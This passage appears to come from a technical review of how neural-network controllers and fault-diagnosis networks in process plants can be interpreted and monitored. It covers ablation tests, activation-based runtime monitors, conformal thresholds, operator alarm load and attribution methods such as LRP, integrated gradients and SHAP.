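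In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) ran this kind of test on Gemma-3-1b, a small language model that Lee had trained further on questions and answers about boiling water reactors. Lee silenced the six units in the model's final processing layer whose average activation had changed most, and scored the model's answers with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference. Training had raised the score from 0.027 to 0.150, and silencing all six units together lowered it to 0.139. When Lee silenced them one at a time, only two had a statistically significant effect, and silencing one of the others raised the score slightly, to 0.152.

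Lee concludes that reactor expertise sits in a circuit of units acting together and gives individual units names such as "procedural logic neuron". The results don't fully support these interpretations. Silencing the six units lowered the BLEU score by 0.011, about 9 percent of what training had gained, so most of the improvement remained. Lee doesn't report silencing six units picked at random, so any six might have caused the same drop. The "procedural logic" label rests on sample answers, since silencing that unit alone had no significant effect on the score. Lee acknowledges that BLEU doesn't measure whether an answer is true. Answering questions is also a very different task from operating a valve.

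Changing a hidden state can strongly affect one output while barely affecting the one that matters. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines a language model that mentions several candidate answers while working through a problem. In 397 cases, the researchers replaced the hidden state just before one candidate with the state from before another. The model then mentioned the substitute in 70 percent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent, against 0.3 percent without any swap. The hidden state controlled the next word or so but barely affected the decision. The test was exploratory and followed a planned experiment that had failed its own technical check, so the results call for some caution. For a plant, they suggest measuring the effect on the command that the operator is questioning rather than on a nearby signal.

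Small control policies have given clearer results. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) examines policies that normally need about 250 steps to settle. When the researchers gave a policy the hidden state of one that had already settled, it needed only about 50. It still needed about 50 when they kept only the few directions in the hidden state that an earlier correlation analysis had picked out and randomised the rest. When they randomised those directions instead and kept the rest, it needed about 250 again. The two tests together are persuasive because they show that the chosen directions were enough and that the others could not replace them.

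Concept bottlenecks allow a similar test. In *Prism*, replacing the concept that the Go agent had assigned to a position changed its move in 69.4 percent of 2,500 trials, so the concepts clearly affected play. Disabling a concept labelled C16 cut the win rate from 100 to 51.8 percent, whereas disabling most of the others cut it by less than five percentage points. The label "C16" would also be unsuitable for a control-room screen because it doesn't describe the concept.

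*LICORICE* (2024) deliberately corrupted a fifth of the concept labels in several simple environments and found that restoring the true labels raised an agent's reward. The choice of concepts also matters a good deal. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested corrections on deliberately weakened policies. In CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, the corrected policies earned 40 percent more reward when the concepts were chosen for their bearing on decisions than with any other selection method. In the video game Boxing, the advantage was 0.5 percent. The corrections in both studies came from a program that knew the true values, which an operator can't count on knowing.

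*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) goes beyond testing and steers a robot policy by adjusting units linked to a type of motion during operation. One version does this with a PID loop. In a plant, this would amount to a second controller acting inside the first, and it would need its own safety case.

These small policies play games, balance poles or move simulated bodies, and none of them runs a process plant. But a network this small would be easier for a plant engineer to test. If it had 64 hidden units, a computer could replace each one in turn across a year of minute-by-minute records and list which commands changed, a calculation that is out of reach for the largest language models. The list would show the effect on the command, but not whether the changed command was better for the column.

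## Can hidden-layer signals show that a decision is unreliable?

A runtime monitor runs beside the network and flags decisions that may be unreliable. Unlike a probe or a concept vector, it can work without engineers choosing which plant quantity to look for. Many monitors compare the current activations with those from the training data and raise a flag when the difference is large. Such a monitor could supply the "unknown field" output that ENEOS and Preferred Networks required of their controller. Operators would also like to know whether a particular valve move is bad, which is a different and harder question.

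### Distance from the training activations

A common measure of how unusual a set of activations is, the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account how much each unit normally varies. Engineers run the finished network over the training data, store the activations $h$ of one hidden layer, and compute their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The covariance matrix records how much each unit varies and which units vary together. For new activations,

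$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

If the units are uncorrelated, $d$ is found by taking each unit's distance from its mean in standard deviations, squaring these distances, adding them up and taking the square root. The monitor flags a decision when $d$ exceeds a threshold. Kimin Lee and colleagues applied this method to the hidden layers of image classifiers in 2018, with a separate mean for each class of image. A controller has no classes, so engineers would fit one mean for all the data or one for each way of running the plant.

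In the toy controller, each activation has a mean of about 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.6, and the three are uncorrelated. The distances for the slightly cold column (state A) and the column that is very cold at high pressure (state C) are

$$d_A = \sqrt{\left(\tfrac{0.6}{0.6}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{-0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{-0.4}{0.6}\right)^2} \approx 1.37$$

$$d_C = \sqrt{\left(\tfrac{3.6}{0.6}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{-0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{2.6}{0.6}\right)^2} \approx 7.43$$

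State B, with its extra feed, is also at 1.37. State D, where the feed has collapsed, is at 1.37 too because its activations are identical to those in A. A threshold of 6 would flag C but miss D.

A single mean and covariance describe only one cloud of points. Suppose a plant makes two products, and a hidden unit is near 0 for one and near 10 for the other. The mean is then 5, so the formula treats 5 as typical even though the unit never took that value in training. The k-nearest-neighbours method (k-NN) avoids this mistake by storing the training activations and using the distance from $h$ to the $k$-th closest one as the score. According to *COMBOOD* (2026), k-NN did best in OpenOOD, a large comparison on images, among the methods that work on an already trained network.

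A common variant of k-NN first scales every list of activations to length one, so that only the relative activations of the units matter. That would be a mistake for the toy controller because the scaled version would not flag C. C's activations, (4, 0, 3), become (0.8, 0, 0.6), and plenty of ordinary states have the same proportions, such as a column that is slightly cold with slightly high pressure. Without scaling, the nearest of 10,000 training states would typically be about 1.5 away from C, compared with less than 0.01 for A and D.

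### Patterns, boxes and surprise

Some monitors store less information. One kind records only which units are on (above zero) and which are off, and flags any pattern that never occurred in training. Engineers can set it to tolerate one or two differences from a known pattern. Another kind draws a box around the known activations by storing the lowest and highest value of each unit. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling proposed boxes in *Outside the Box* (2020), and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) builds on the idea. *RangeAD* (2026) checks one interval per unit, which adds almost no computation because the network has already computed the activations.

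Neither kind of monitor suits the toy controller well. Its three units have eight on/off combinations, and all eight appear equally often in the training data, so the pattern monitor can never raise a flag. The size of the box depends on how much data was used to build it. If the readings were independent, a week of minute-by-minute data would typically contain activations up to about 3.8, so the 4 in state C would fall just outside the box. A year of data would typically contain activations up to about 4.7, so C would fall inside, even though the combination of 4 and 3 might never have occurred.

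Surprise adequacy is a score that researchers first proposed for choosing test cases. Its likelihood version places a small bump $K$ on each of the $n$ stored activations $h_i$ and measures how thinly the bumps cover the new point:

$$\text{surprise}(h) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(h-h_i)\right)$$

Another version, for classifiers, uses distances. It takes the distance from the new activation to the nearest stored activation of the predicted class, and divides it by the distance from that neighbour to the nearest stored activation of any other class. A high ratio means that the new point is far from its predicted class compared with the gap between classes. This version could suit a network that names faults, but a valve opening is a continuous number, so only the likelihood version applies directly to valve control.

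### Monitors that learn what failure looks like

The methods so far need only normal data. Other methods look for signs that the network is making an error. SelfChecker, a 2021 monitor for classifiers, estimates which class the activations in each hidden layer most resemble, and raises an alarm when selected layers disagree with the final answer. In fault diagnosis, such an alarm is easy to understand. For example, the activations in earlier layers might resemble those for a blocked pipe when the network's output is a leaking valve. Other monitors are themselves trained networks. The monitor in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) computes 112 features from each point where it reads the activations and passes them to a small recurrent network, which outputs one score.

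The version closest to control is *SAFE* (2025), which monitors robot policies. Its designers recorded complete attempts at tasks, labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and trained a small network $g$ on the policy's last hidden layer. With $e_\tau$ for the activations at step $\tau$ and $\sigma$ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the simpler version has the score

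$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

Training raises this sum during failed attempts and lowers it during successful ones. The label applies to the whole attempt, so nobody has to mark the moment when it went wrong.

This method would be hard to apply in a plant. A robot's attempt has a beginning and an end, but a distillation column runs for months, so there is no obvious time to start the sum. Plants also have few recorded failures, and poor valve moves aren't labelled as such. A simulator could supply labels by running alternative moves, but the labels would be only as accurate as the simulator.

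### Results on robots, time series and machine sounds

Comparisons of monitors usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. *SAFE* reports the AUROC for four combinations of robot policy and simulated benchmark. In the main benchmark, the researchers kept three of the ten tasks, chosen at random, out of the monitor's training. They repeated this random choice three times. The averages were as follows.

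| Monitor | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| k-NN, plain distance | 0.809 | 0.696 |
| k-NN, ignoring overall size | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 0.713 | 0.708 |
| Trained failure predictor (SAFE-MLP) | 0.814 | 0.780 |

On familiar tasks, a simple distance measure worked as well as a network trained on failures. It did worse than the network on new tasks, where an unfamiliar state was no longer a sign that something had gone wrong. Results also varied widely around the averages. For one policy, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.884 on familiar tasks but 0.528 on new ones, which is barely better than guessing.

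*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports scores that look lower for similar monitors, but it uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. For a policy that succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.64 on familiar tasks and 0.61 on new ones, while a k-NN monitor scored 0.54 and 0.70. On real robots, the Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Balanced accuracy measures performance at one threshold, so it is closer than AUROC to what an operator would experience.

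Plant data are time series, and the best comparison of monitors for such data covers classification rather than control. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) trained networks on half the classes in each of 13 datasets and tested whether eight kinds of monitor could recognise the other half as new. Most did poorly. Those that modelled the hidden layer did better, especially one that finds the main directions in which the training activations vary and measures how much of each new set of activations lies outside them. Such monitors took a fraction of a millisecond per sample, so speed would not be an obstacle in a plant.

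Gungor and colleagues also found that this leftover score worked better where the network was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.885 under standard training. A monitor based on the score would therefore probably be weak when the network is weak, and so unlikely to make up for the network's errors.

*AP-OOD* (2026) comes closer to plant equipment by using hidden-layer signals from a network trained on recordings of industrial machines. Its method separates unfamiliar recordings from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.929. But with the threshold low enough to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar recordings, it also flagged 22 percent of the familiar ones. A method with an AUROC above 0.9 can therefore still produce too many false alarms for a control room.

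### When the network discards the evidence

State D in the toy controller illustrates feature collapse, in which a network gives the same or nearly the same activations for states that differ in important ways. Changing the threshold or the distance measure cannot fix this.

Besides turning negative numbers into zeros, a layer can lose information by having fewer units than inputs. Each unit responds to one weighted sum of the inputs, and 10 sums cannot determine 30 numbers. If a layer with 10 units receives 30 measurements, the measurements can therefore change in at least 20 independent ways without changing any activation. A layer with 64 units need not lose information this way, but it can still lose information by turning negative numbers into zeros.

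Reading an earlier layer may help, since each layer can only pass on what the previous one kept, but it doesn't always. Gungor and colleagues tried several depths and got the best average results from the layer just before the output. Engineers can test a particular controller by simulating the faults they fear, such as a lost feed or a frozen pressure reading, and comparing the activations before and after. If the sensor readings change a lot but the activations hardly change, a monitor on that layer will not detect the fault.

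A check on the inputs avoids the problem. The toy controller's inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their Mahalanobis distance is the square root of the sum of their squares. This distance is 1 for states A and B, 5 for C and 6.1 for D. The following table compares the checks on the two dangerous states.

| Check | C: very cold, high pressure | D: feed collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, activations | Flag | No flag |
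| k-NN, plain distance | Flag | No flag |
| k-NN, scaled to length one | No flag | No flag |
| On/off patterns | No flag | No flag |
| Box from a week of data | Flag | No flag |
| Box from a year of data | No flag | No flag |
| Mahalanobis distance, inputs | Flag | Flag |

In this example, monitoring the hidden layer adds nothing to the input check. It would help if the controller also received a reading that it ignored, such as the outdoor temperature with a weight of zero. On the hottest day in ten years, the input check would raise an alarm even though the temperature had no effect on the command, while a monitor on the activations would correctly raise none.

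*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) argues that anomalies in a policy's hidden layers indicate failure better than unusual raw observations do. The argument makes sense for camera images, where most changes have nothing to do with the task. It is less convincing for 30 plant instruments that engineers chose because each one matters.

Input checks have weaknesses too. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) tested k-NN, apparently on the raw inputs, on three datasets for predicting a number, such as a house price or wine quality. The AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.69. An input check also misses a drifting thermometer as long as its readings stay plausible.

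### Checking the controller against the plant

The monitor also checks whether the plant responds normally. A separate model predicts the next readings from the current readings and the command, and the monitor compares this prediction with the actual readings. This would reveal a stuck valve even if each reading looked normal on its own.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 such detectors on six simulated control tasks, with ten separately trained controllers per task. They introduced four faults: noisy sensors, sensor dropout, a sudden shift in the readings, and stuck actuators. None of the detectors uses information from the controller's hidden layers. Their own detector combines a model that predicts the next state with one that predicts the previous state. It had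 the highest average AUROC, 0.958. The next-state model alone did about as well and raised the alarm roughly two steps sooner, so they recommend using it by itself.

Detectors that did not use the plant's response scored lower. A Mahalanobis distance on the measured state scored 0.827. An ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same job, scored 0.864 when the monitor used only the differences between the members' predictions. A monitor that compared a different ensemble's predictions with the readings that followed scored 0.917. This suggests that it is worth waiting a moment to see how the process responds if there is time, which there may not be with a column that takes an hour to respond.

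Engineers can also use an ensemble as the controller itself and show the operator how far its members' proposed valve openings disagree. In state D, some members might have learned a response to low feed and others not, so their disagreement could reveal a problem that isn't visible in one network's hidden layer. But all the members learn from the same data, and they may agree on a bad command. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) left ensembles out of its comparison of robot monitors partly because of the computation they require. That matters much less for small networks. In the comparison by Mittag and colleagues, the ensemble that measured disagreement needed about three microseconds per step.

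Some faults were hard for nearly every detector to catch. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), an earlier study, tested eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated moon landing and reports the best result for each fault. Sensor noise was almost perfectly detectable, but late readings reached an AUROC of only 0.70, and catching 95 percent of them meant also flagging 85 percent of normal readings. A late reading is hard to spot because it was normal a few minutes earlier. Slow drift reached 0.87, with 49 percent of normal readings flagged. Plants have both problems, since laboratory results arrive late and heat exchangers foul gradually.

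*OOD-RL-Bench* also shows that comparing the faulty end of a run with its healthy beginning can make a useless monitor look good, because its scores tend to drift during a run even when nothing is wrong. One monitor's result fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when the researchers instead compared each moment with the same moment in a healthy run. In a plant, a monitor built on winter data and tested on a summer fault might be detecting only the change of season, not the fault.

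None of these studies compares a controller's hidden layer with its inputs and with the plant's response on the same task, so the robot and simulated-control scores don't show which source of information is best. Once a check flags a decision, it could switch control to another method. In *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, Saxena and Scheinker (2026) simulate a learned controller that sets 22 magnets in a particle accelerator. A separate network compresses each beam measurement to three numbers. When their Mahalanobis distance is too large, a slower method that tunes the magnets by trial takes over.

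As one magnet moved up to a metre out of place, the distance rose from roughly 2–4 to 5–6. If these are squared distances, as in the paper's formula, and normal measurements follow the bell curve that the method assumes, 11 to 17 percent of normal measurements would lie at least as far out as 5–6. Switching to a fallback controller at that distance would therefore cause frequent needless switches. These might be tolerable in an accelerator, where the fallback is merely slow, but they could disturb a distillation column more than a mediocre command would.

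### Conformal prediction and the choice of threshold

Every monitor needs a threshold, and conformal prediction is a principled way of setting one. Engineers collect scores from $n$ ordinary cases that played no part in building the monitor, choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$, and set the threshold at the score in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the lowest. With 999 ordinary cases and $\alpha = 0.01$, it is the 990th score. A new ordinary case will then exceed the threshold at most 1 percent of the time, whatever the distribution of the scores. *SAFE* uses a version in which the threshold changes during the task, so that a successful run has at most a chance $\alpha$ of raising any alarm from start to finish.

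The conformal method limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many bad decisions the monitor catches. Even a monitor that scored every decision at random could still have a valid conformal threshold. The method also assumes that new cases come from the same conditions as the cases used to set the threshold, and that the order of the cases doesn't matter. Order does matter for readings taken a minute apart, because they are related, and conditions change when a plant switches its feed or reopens after maintenance.

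*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested *SAFE*'s hidden-layer monitor on robots facing clutter, new objects and different lighting. The monitor was scored with F1, which combines the share of failures it catches with the share of its flags that are right. For one policy on a real robot arm, the standard monitor averaged 0.41 over nine threshold settings. Adding deliberately disturbed runs to the monitor's training data raised this to 0.58, and adding them to the threshold-setting data as well gave 0.54. Flagging every run would have scored 0.73, which implies that about 58 percent of the runs failed.

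Monitors did better with the other policies, and the extra data helped in most cases, so the approach isn't hopeless. A plant could similarly include simulated disturbances in the data used to train the monitor and set its threshold, but somebody has to think of those disturbances beforehand.

The threshold also affects how quickly a warning arrives. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a detector with its threshold at the highest score from normal running took on average 272 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm. In the later comparison by the same researchers, the same kind of detector took 12.5 steps with a threshold that about 5 percent of normal steps exceeded. The tasks and faults differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap, but an operator can't get both very few false alarms and very early warnings from the same monitor.

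### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Most activation monitors measure whether a decision is unfamiliar, but an operator wants to know whether it is wrong. A decision can be unfamiliar but correct, or familiar but wrong.

The network can make a bad decision in a familiar state. In the drifting thermometer example, no monitor that compares inputs or activations with the training data will flag the extra steam. Such a monitor will also miss wasteful actions that the network learned to take in ordinary conditions, perhaps from the records of operators who did the same.

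The controller can also make a good decision in an unfamiliar state. If the refinery starts processing a new type of crude, every monitor may raise alarms for a week even though the controller is working well. *SAFE* makes this argument about robots that meet new tasks all the time, and the larger gap on new tasks in its results supports it.

*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) gives a small example in which robots scooped rice while the researchers tracked the Mahalanobis distance of each policy's encoded observations from its training data. For the weakest policy, the distance peaked at about 160, when the spoon moved outside the bowl and the robot got stuck. But the policy that scooped best had about the same distances as another of the better policies, which scooped less well. The researchers conclude that the distance is more useful for spotting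 bad states than for predicting how well a task will go.

In a control room, "conditions unlike the training data" is a better warning than "decision unreliable", because the monitor measures distance from the training data, which isn't enough to show that a decision is unreliable. Operators who see the controller cope well under a "decision unreliable" warning will have good reason to stop believing it.

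### How many flags would an operator see?

Bad decisions are rare in a well-run plant, and this greatly reduces the value of each flag. Suppose a controller makes 10,000 decisions a week, about one a minute, and 10 of them are bad. A monitor catches 95 percent of the bad ones and falsely flags 5 percent of the rest:

$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 9{,}990 = 9.5 + 499.5 = 509$$

Of these 509 flags, 9.5 are real, or just under 2 percent, so the operator would have to check about 53 flags to find one bad decision. The robots in the *SAFECAST* tests failed in more than half their runs, so a much larger share of the same monitor's flags would be real there.

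Very few monitors are even this good. The table below shows results for the same imaginary plant using false-alarm rates from Mittag and colleagues' comparison of 15 detectors, each with its threshold set to catch 95 percent of faulty moments. These results are only a rough guide because the rates come from simulated tasks and the detectors check the measured state or the plant's response, not a hidden layer.

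| Detector | False flags on normal decisions | Flags per day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary monitor above | 5% | 73 | 1.9% |
| Forward and backward models | 12.8% | 184 | 0.7% |
| Ensemble checked against the plant's response | 22.0% | 315 | 0.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 34.5% | 494 | 0.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance on the measured state | 38.5% | 551 | 0.2% |

The alarm standard ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, treats about 150 alarms a day as very likely acceptable for one operator and about 300 as the most that is manageable. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide, recommends an average of no more than about one every ten minutes. The imaginary monitor's 73 flags a day would take up about half of the acceptable load, before counting any alarms from pumps or valves. If each flag took five minutes to check, somebody would spend about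 six hours a day checking them. The best of the real detectors would exceed the acceptable load.

The Japanese examples address the problem but don't quantify it. In the pipe-corrosion case summarised by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, alerts should be infrequent enough that operators and inspectors don't spend too much time checking them. ENEOS and Preferred Networks wanted their controller to bring the number of existing alarms caused by disturbances as close to zero as possible. A monitor that added 73 flags a day would undo some of that benefit.

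Engineers can reduce operators' workload by showing each run of flags as one event. Flags tend to come in runs because a plant in an unusual state will probably still be in it a minute later. If the false flags came in runs of ten, 500 a week would become 50 events, or about seven a day. Engineers can also raise the threshold, but for half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent, and the monitor would then miss more bad decisions.

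If two monitors each caught 95 percent of bad decisions, falsely flagged 5 percent of the others and made their errors independently, flagging only the decisions they agreed on would leave about 25 false flags a week and still catch nine of the ten bad decisions. More than a quarter of the flags would then be correct. Two monitors on the same hidden layer would be far from independent, because they would falsely flag the same harmless states and miss the same lost feed. A hidden-layer monitor and a check on the plant's response would be closer to independent.

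The share of flags that are correct also changes if the monitor doesn't interrupt operators and they consult it only when a move worries them. At Yokkaichi, operators called a colleague about moves they found strange. Suppose operators question 20 moves a week and 5 of those are bad. With the same error rates, the monitor would flag 4.75 of the bad moves and 0.75 of the 15 good ones, so 86 percent of its flags would be correct. That is probably too optimistic, because moves that operators find strange often come from states that the monitor also tends to flag. If it flagged 30 percent of these good moves, about half of its flags would be correct, which is still some 27 times the share when it flags decisions all week.

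## Can a network's diagnosis be traced to the measurements behind it?

A runtime monitor can warn an operator that conditions are unusual, but it usually doesn't identify which instrument to check. Attribution methods are meant to fill this gap by scoring how much each input contributed to an output. Most of the published explainability work on plants applies these methods to fault diagnosis, where the output is the name of a fault, and the results below are about diagnosis unless they mention control. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) lists six attribution methods that researchers have applied to fault diagnosis, using raw signals, frequency spectra and combinations of the two.

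### How the scores are computed

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Multiplying it by the input's deviation from normal gives a simple attribution, called gradient times input:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The toy controller sets a steam valve from the deviations of temperature, feed flow and pressure. It is piecewise linear, so these scores add up exactly to its command.

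| State | Temperature | Feed flow | Pressure | Change in valve opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slightly cold | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2% |
| B: extra feed | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2% |
| C: very cold, high pressure | +8 | 0 | −6 | +2% |
| D: slightly cold, feed collapsed | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2% |

Like the activations, the scores distinguish A, B and C from one another.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward through the hidden layers. It treats the output value as an amount of "relevance" and shares it among the units of the layer before, in proportion to what each one contributed. It then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. Agarwal, Tamer and Budman (2021), in *Explainability*, use a version called the epsilon rule. With $a_i$ for the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ for the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer,

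$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj} + \epsilon}\,R_j$$

In state C, the cold-column unit contributes 8 and the pressure unit −6, for a total of 2. With $\epsilon = 0$, the cold-column unit gets $8/2 \times 2 = 8$ and the pressure unit gets −6. The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the division stable when contributions almost cancel. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, they would get 6.4 and −4.8, and the missing 0.4 would go to neither. A larger $\epsilon$ leaves fewer and less noisy scores.

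Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) is for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over a grid of data. In a plant, the grid might have one row per sensor and one column per second. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces its own grid of activations, $A^k$. Grad-CAM gives that grid a weight $\alpha_k$, which is the average gradient of the class score $y$ over its $Z$ positions, and adds up the weighted grids:

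$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad \text{map}_p = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p\right)$$

Software then stretches the map to the size of the input. One position in the last layer usually covers several neighbouring inputs, so the map may highlight a sensor partly because an engineer placed it next to an important one in the input grid.

Integrated gradients compares the present input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as normal operation. It moves from the baseline to the present input in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

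$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the difference between the output now and the output at the baseline.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) needs only inputs and outputs. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The method measures how much the output changes when input $i$ takes its real value, does this for every subset $S$ of the other inputs, and takes a weighted average:

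$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the number of inputs, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ have their real values and the rest have typical ones. With 52 inputs there are about $4.5\times10^{15}$ subsets, so practical programs use approximations. In *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) score patches of inputs and consider far fewer subsets, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of patches instead of exponentially. They claim this makes real-time monitoring feasible.

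LRP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients all calculate through the hidden layers, but they don't all reveal something about those layers. Integrated gradients gives the same scores for any two networks that have the same output for every input, however different their hidden layers are. This property is called implementation invariance. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that epsilon-rule LRP is equivalent to gradient times input for networks built from $\max(0,\cdot)$ units without constant offsets, so in those networks too the hidden layers are only a means of calculating the scores. Grad-CAM does reveal something about the hidden layers, because its map is made of hidden activations.

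### A correct attribution for a bad move

In state D, where adding steam is a mistake, gradient times input attributes the command entirely to temperature and not at all to feed. This describes the network accurately, since returning the temperature to normal would bring the command to zero, while returning the feed to normal would leave it at +2. But the move is wrong because the feed had no influence on it, and the operator sees the same scores as in state A, where the move is fine.

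Switching to SHAP doesn't help, because its scores here are also identical to those for state A. Measured against the average of the training data, they are +1.2 for temperature, −0.8 for feed and +0.8 for pressure. The feed score is negative because the network adds steam when there is excess feed, and there is none.

A diagnosis network can fail like this too. If it diagnoses a sticking steam valve from temperature and pressure and ignores a feed reading of zero, the attribution will list temperature and pressure. An attribution score of zero may mean the reading is normal or the network has ignored an abnormal one. To tell these apart, the operator also needs to see how far each reading is from normal. For example, "Feed: six standard deviations below normal, contribution zero" would be a useful warning.

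### The Tennessee Eastman process

Much of the research uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a stripper and a compressor. Researchers can simulate 20 standard disturbances, such as a lost feed or a sticking valve.

Agarwal and colleagues used LRP mainly to improve their networks, one for detecting faults and another for identifying which fault had occurred. They trained on 500 samples of normal operation and 480 samples of each of 17 faults, leaving out three faults that are notoriously hard to detect. They averaged each input's relevance over the samples the network classified correctly, removed the inputs with very low scores, retrained the network and repeated the process.

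| Task and data | Inputs, before and after | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, current readings | 52 → 24 | 91.55% → 93.23% |
| Detection, with two earlier readings | 72 → 50 | 93.50% → 96.43% |
| Diagnosis, current readings | 52 → 33 | 81.90% → 83.15% |
| Diagnosis, with ten earlier readings | 363 → 235 | 83.08% → 88.41% |

Removing the low-scoring inputs should have hurt accuracy if their scores had been badly wrong, so the result is modest evidence that LRP found inputs the task didn't need. It is unclear how much of the gain came from removing them, because the sizes of the hidden layers also changed from round to round. According to the description of the method, relevance is computed on the training data, but according to the list of steps, it is computed on the test data. If the list is right, the inputs were chosen partly using test data, and the accuracies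 are somewhat optimistic.

The averages also describe a typical correct diagnosis. For fault 1, a change in the ratio of two feed components, they single out variables that did drift from normal after the fault. But an operator who doubts a particular diagnosis needs the scores for that case, which the network may have misdiagnosed.

Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, compared integrated gradients with SHAP on a recurrent network, averaging the scores over the first 100 samples after each disturbance. For fault 11, a disturbance in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, both methods gave by far the highest scores to the reactor temperature and the cooling-water valve. For fault 8, a varying feed composition, they disagreed. The network identified both faults with 99 percent accuracy. These are some of the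 normalised scores for fault 8:

| Variable | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling water, outlet temperature | 6.37 | 1.60 |
| Reactor cooling water, flow | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Compressor work | −0.18 | 5.04 |
| Separator cooling water, outlet temperature | −0.24 | 2.28 |
| Stripper temperature | 0.27 | −3.19 |

An engineer would go to the reactor if following the first column and to the compressor if following the second. The methods also differed on faults 12, 18 and 20. Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be more informative because the variables it picked for fault 8 had moved further from normal. But that movement shows what happened in the plant, and the network may have relied on a variable that moved less. They don't discuss the stripper temperature's strongly negative SHAP score, which presumably means the temperature counted against the diagnosis.

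Even where the methods agree, they often identify a symptom. The plant's controllers respond to a disturbance, so the most informative variable may be the valve compensating for it. When feed A is lost, both methods single out the feed A valve, which is helpful. But for most faults that affect the reactor, the same three variables dominate: the reactor temperature and the temperature and flow of its cooling water. From these, an operator can tell which part of the plant is in trouble but not which fault is responsible.

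In *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, Krohling (2025) used SHAP to select the most important variables and then, to get closer to causes, ran several algorithms that infer cause-and-effect graphs from data. The graphs and the SHAP scores both pointed to the cooling and separation systems. Part of this agreement probably comes from the method, because the graphs could hardly point to variables that Krohling had already removed using SHAP.

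Integrated gradients is also difficult to use in plants with more than one normal operating mode. Suppose the toy controller's plant makes a second product that needs more feed, so that state B is normal for that product. If the baseline is the normal state for the first product, the feed scores +2 throughout production of the second, although nothing is wrong. *Enhancing Operator's Trust in AI-Based Process Monitoring Technologies* (2022) makes this objection to earlier methods. It proposes a separate baseline for each operating mode and a program that identifies the current mode from live data. The explanation then also depends on that program, and may be wrong while the plant is moving between modes.

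### Abnormal events in nuclear plants

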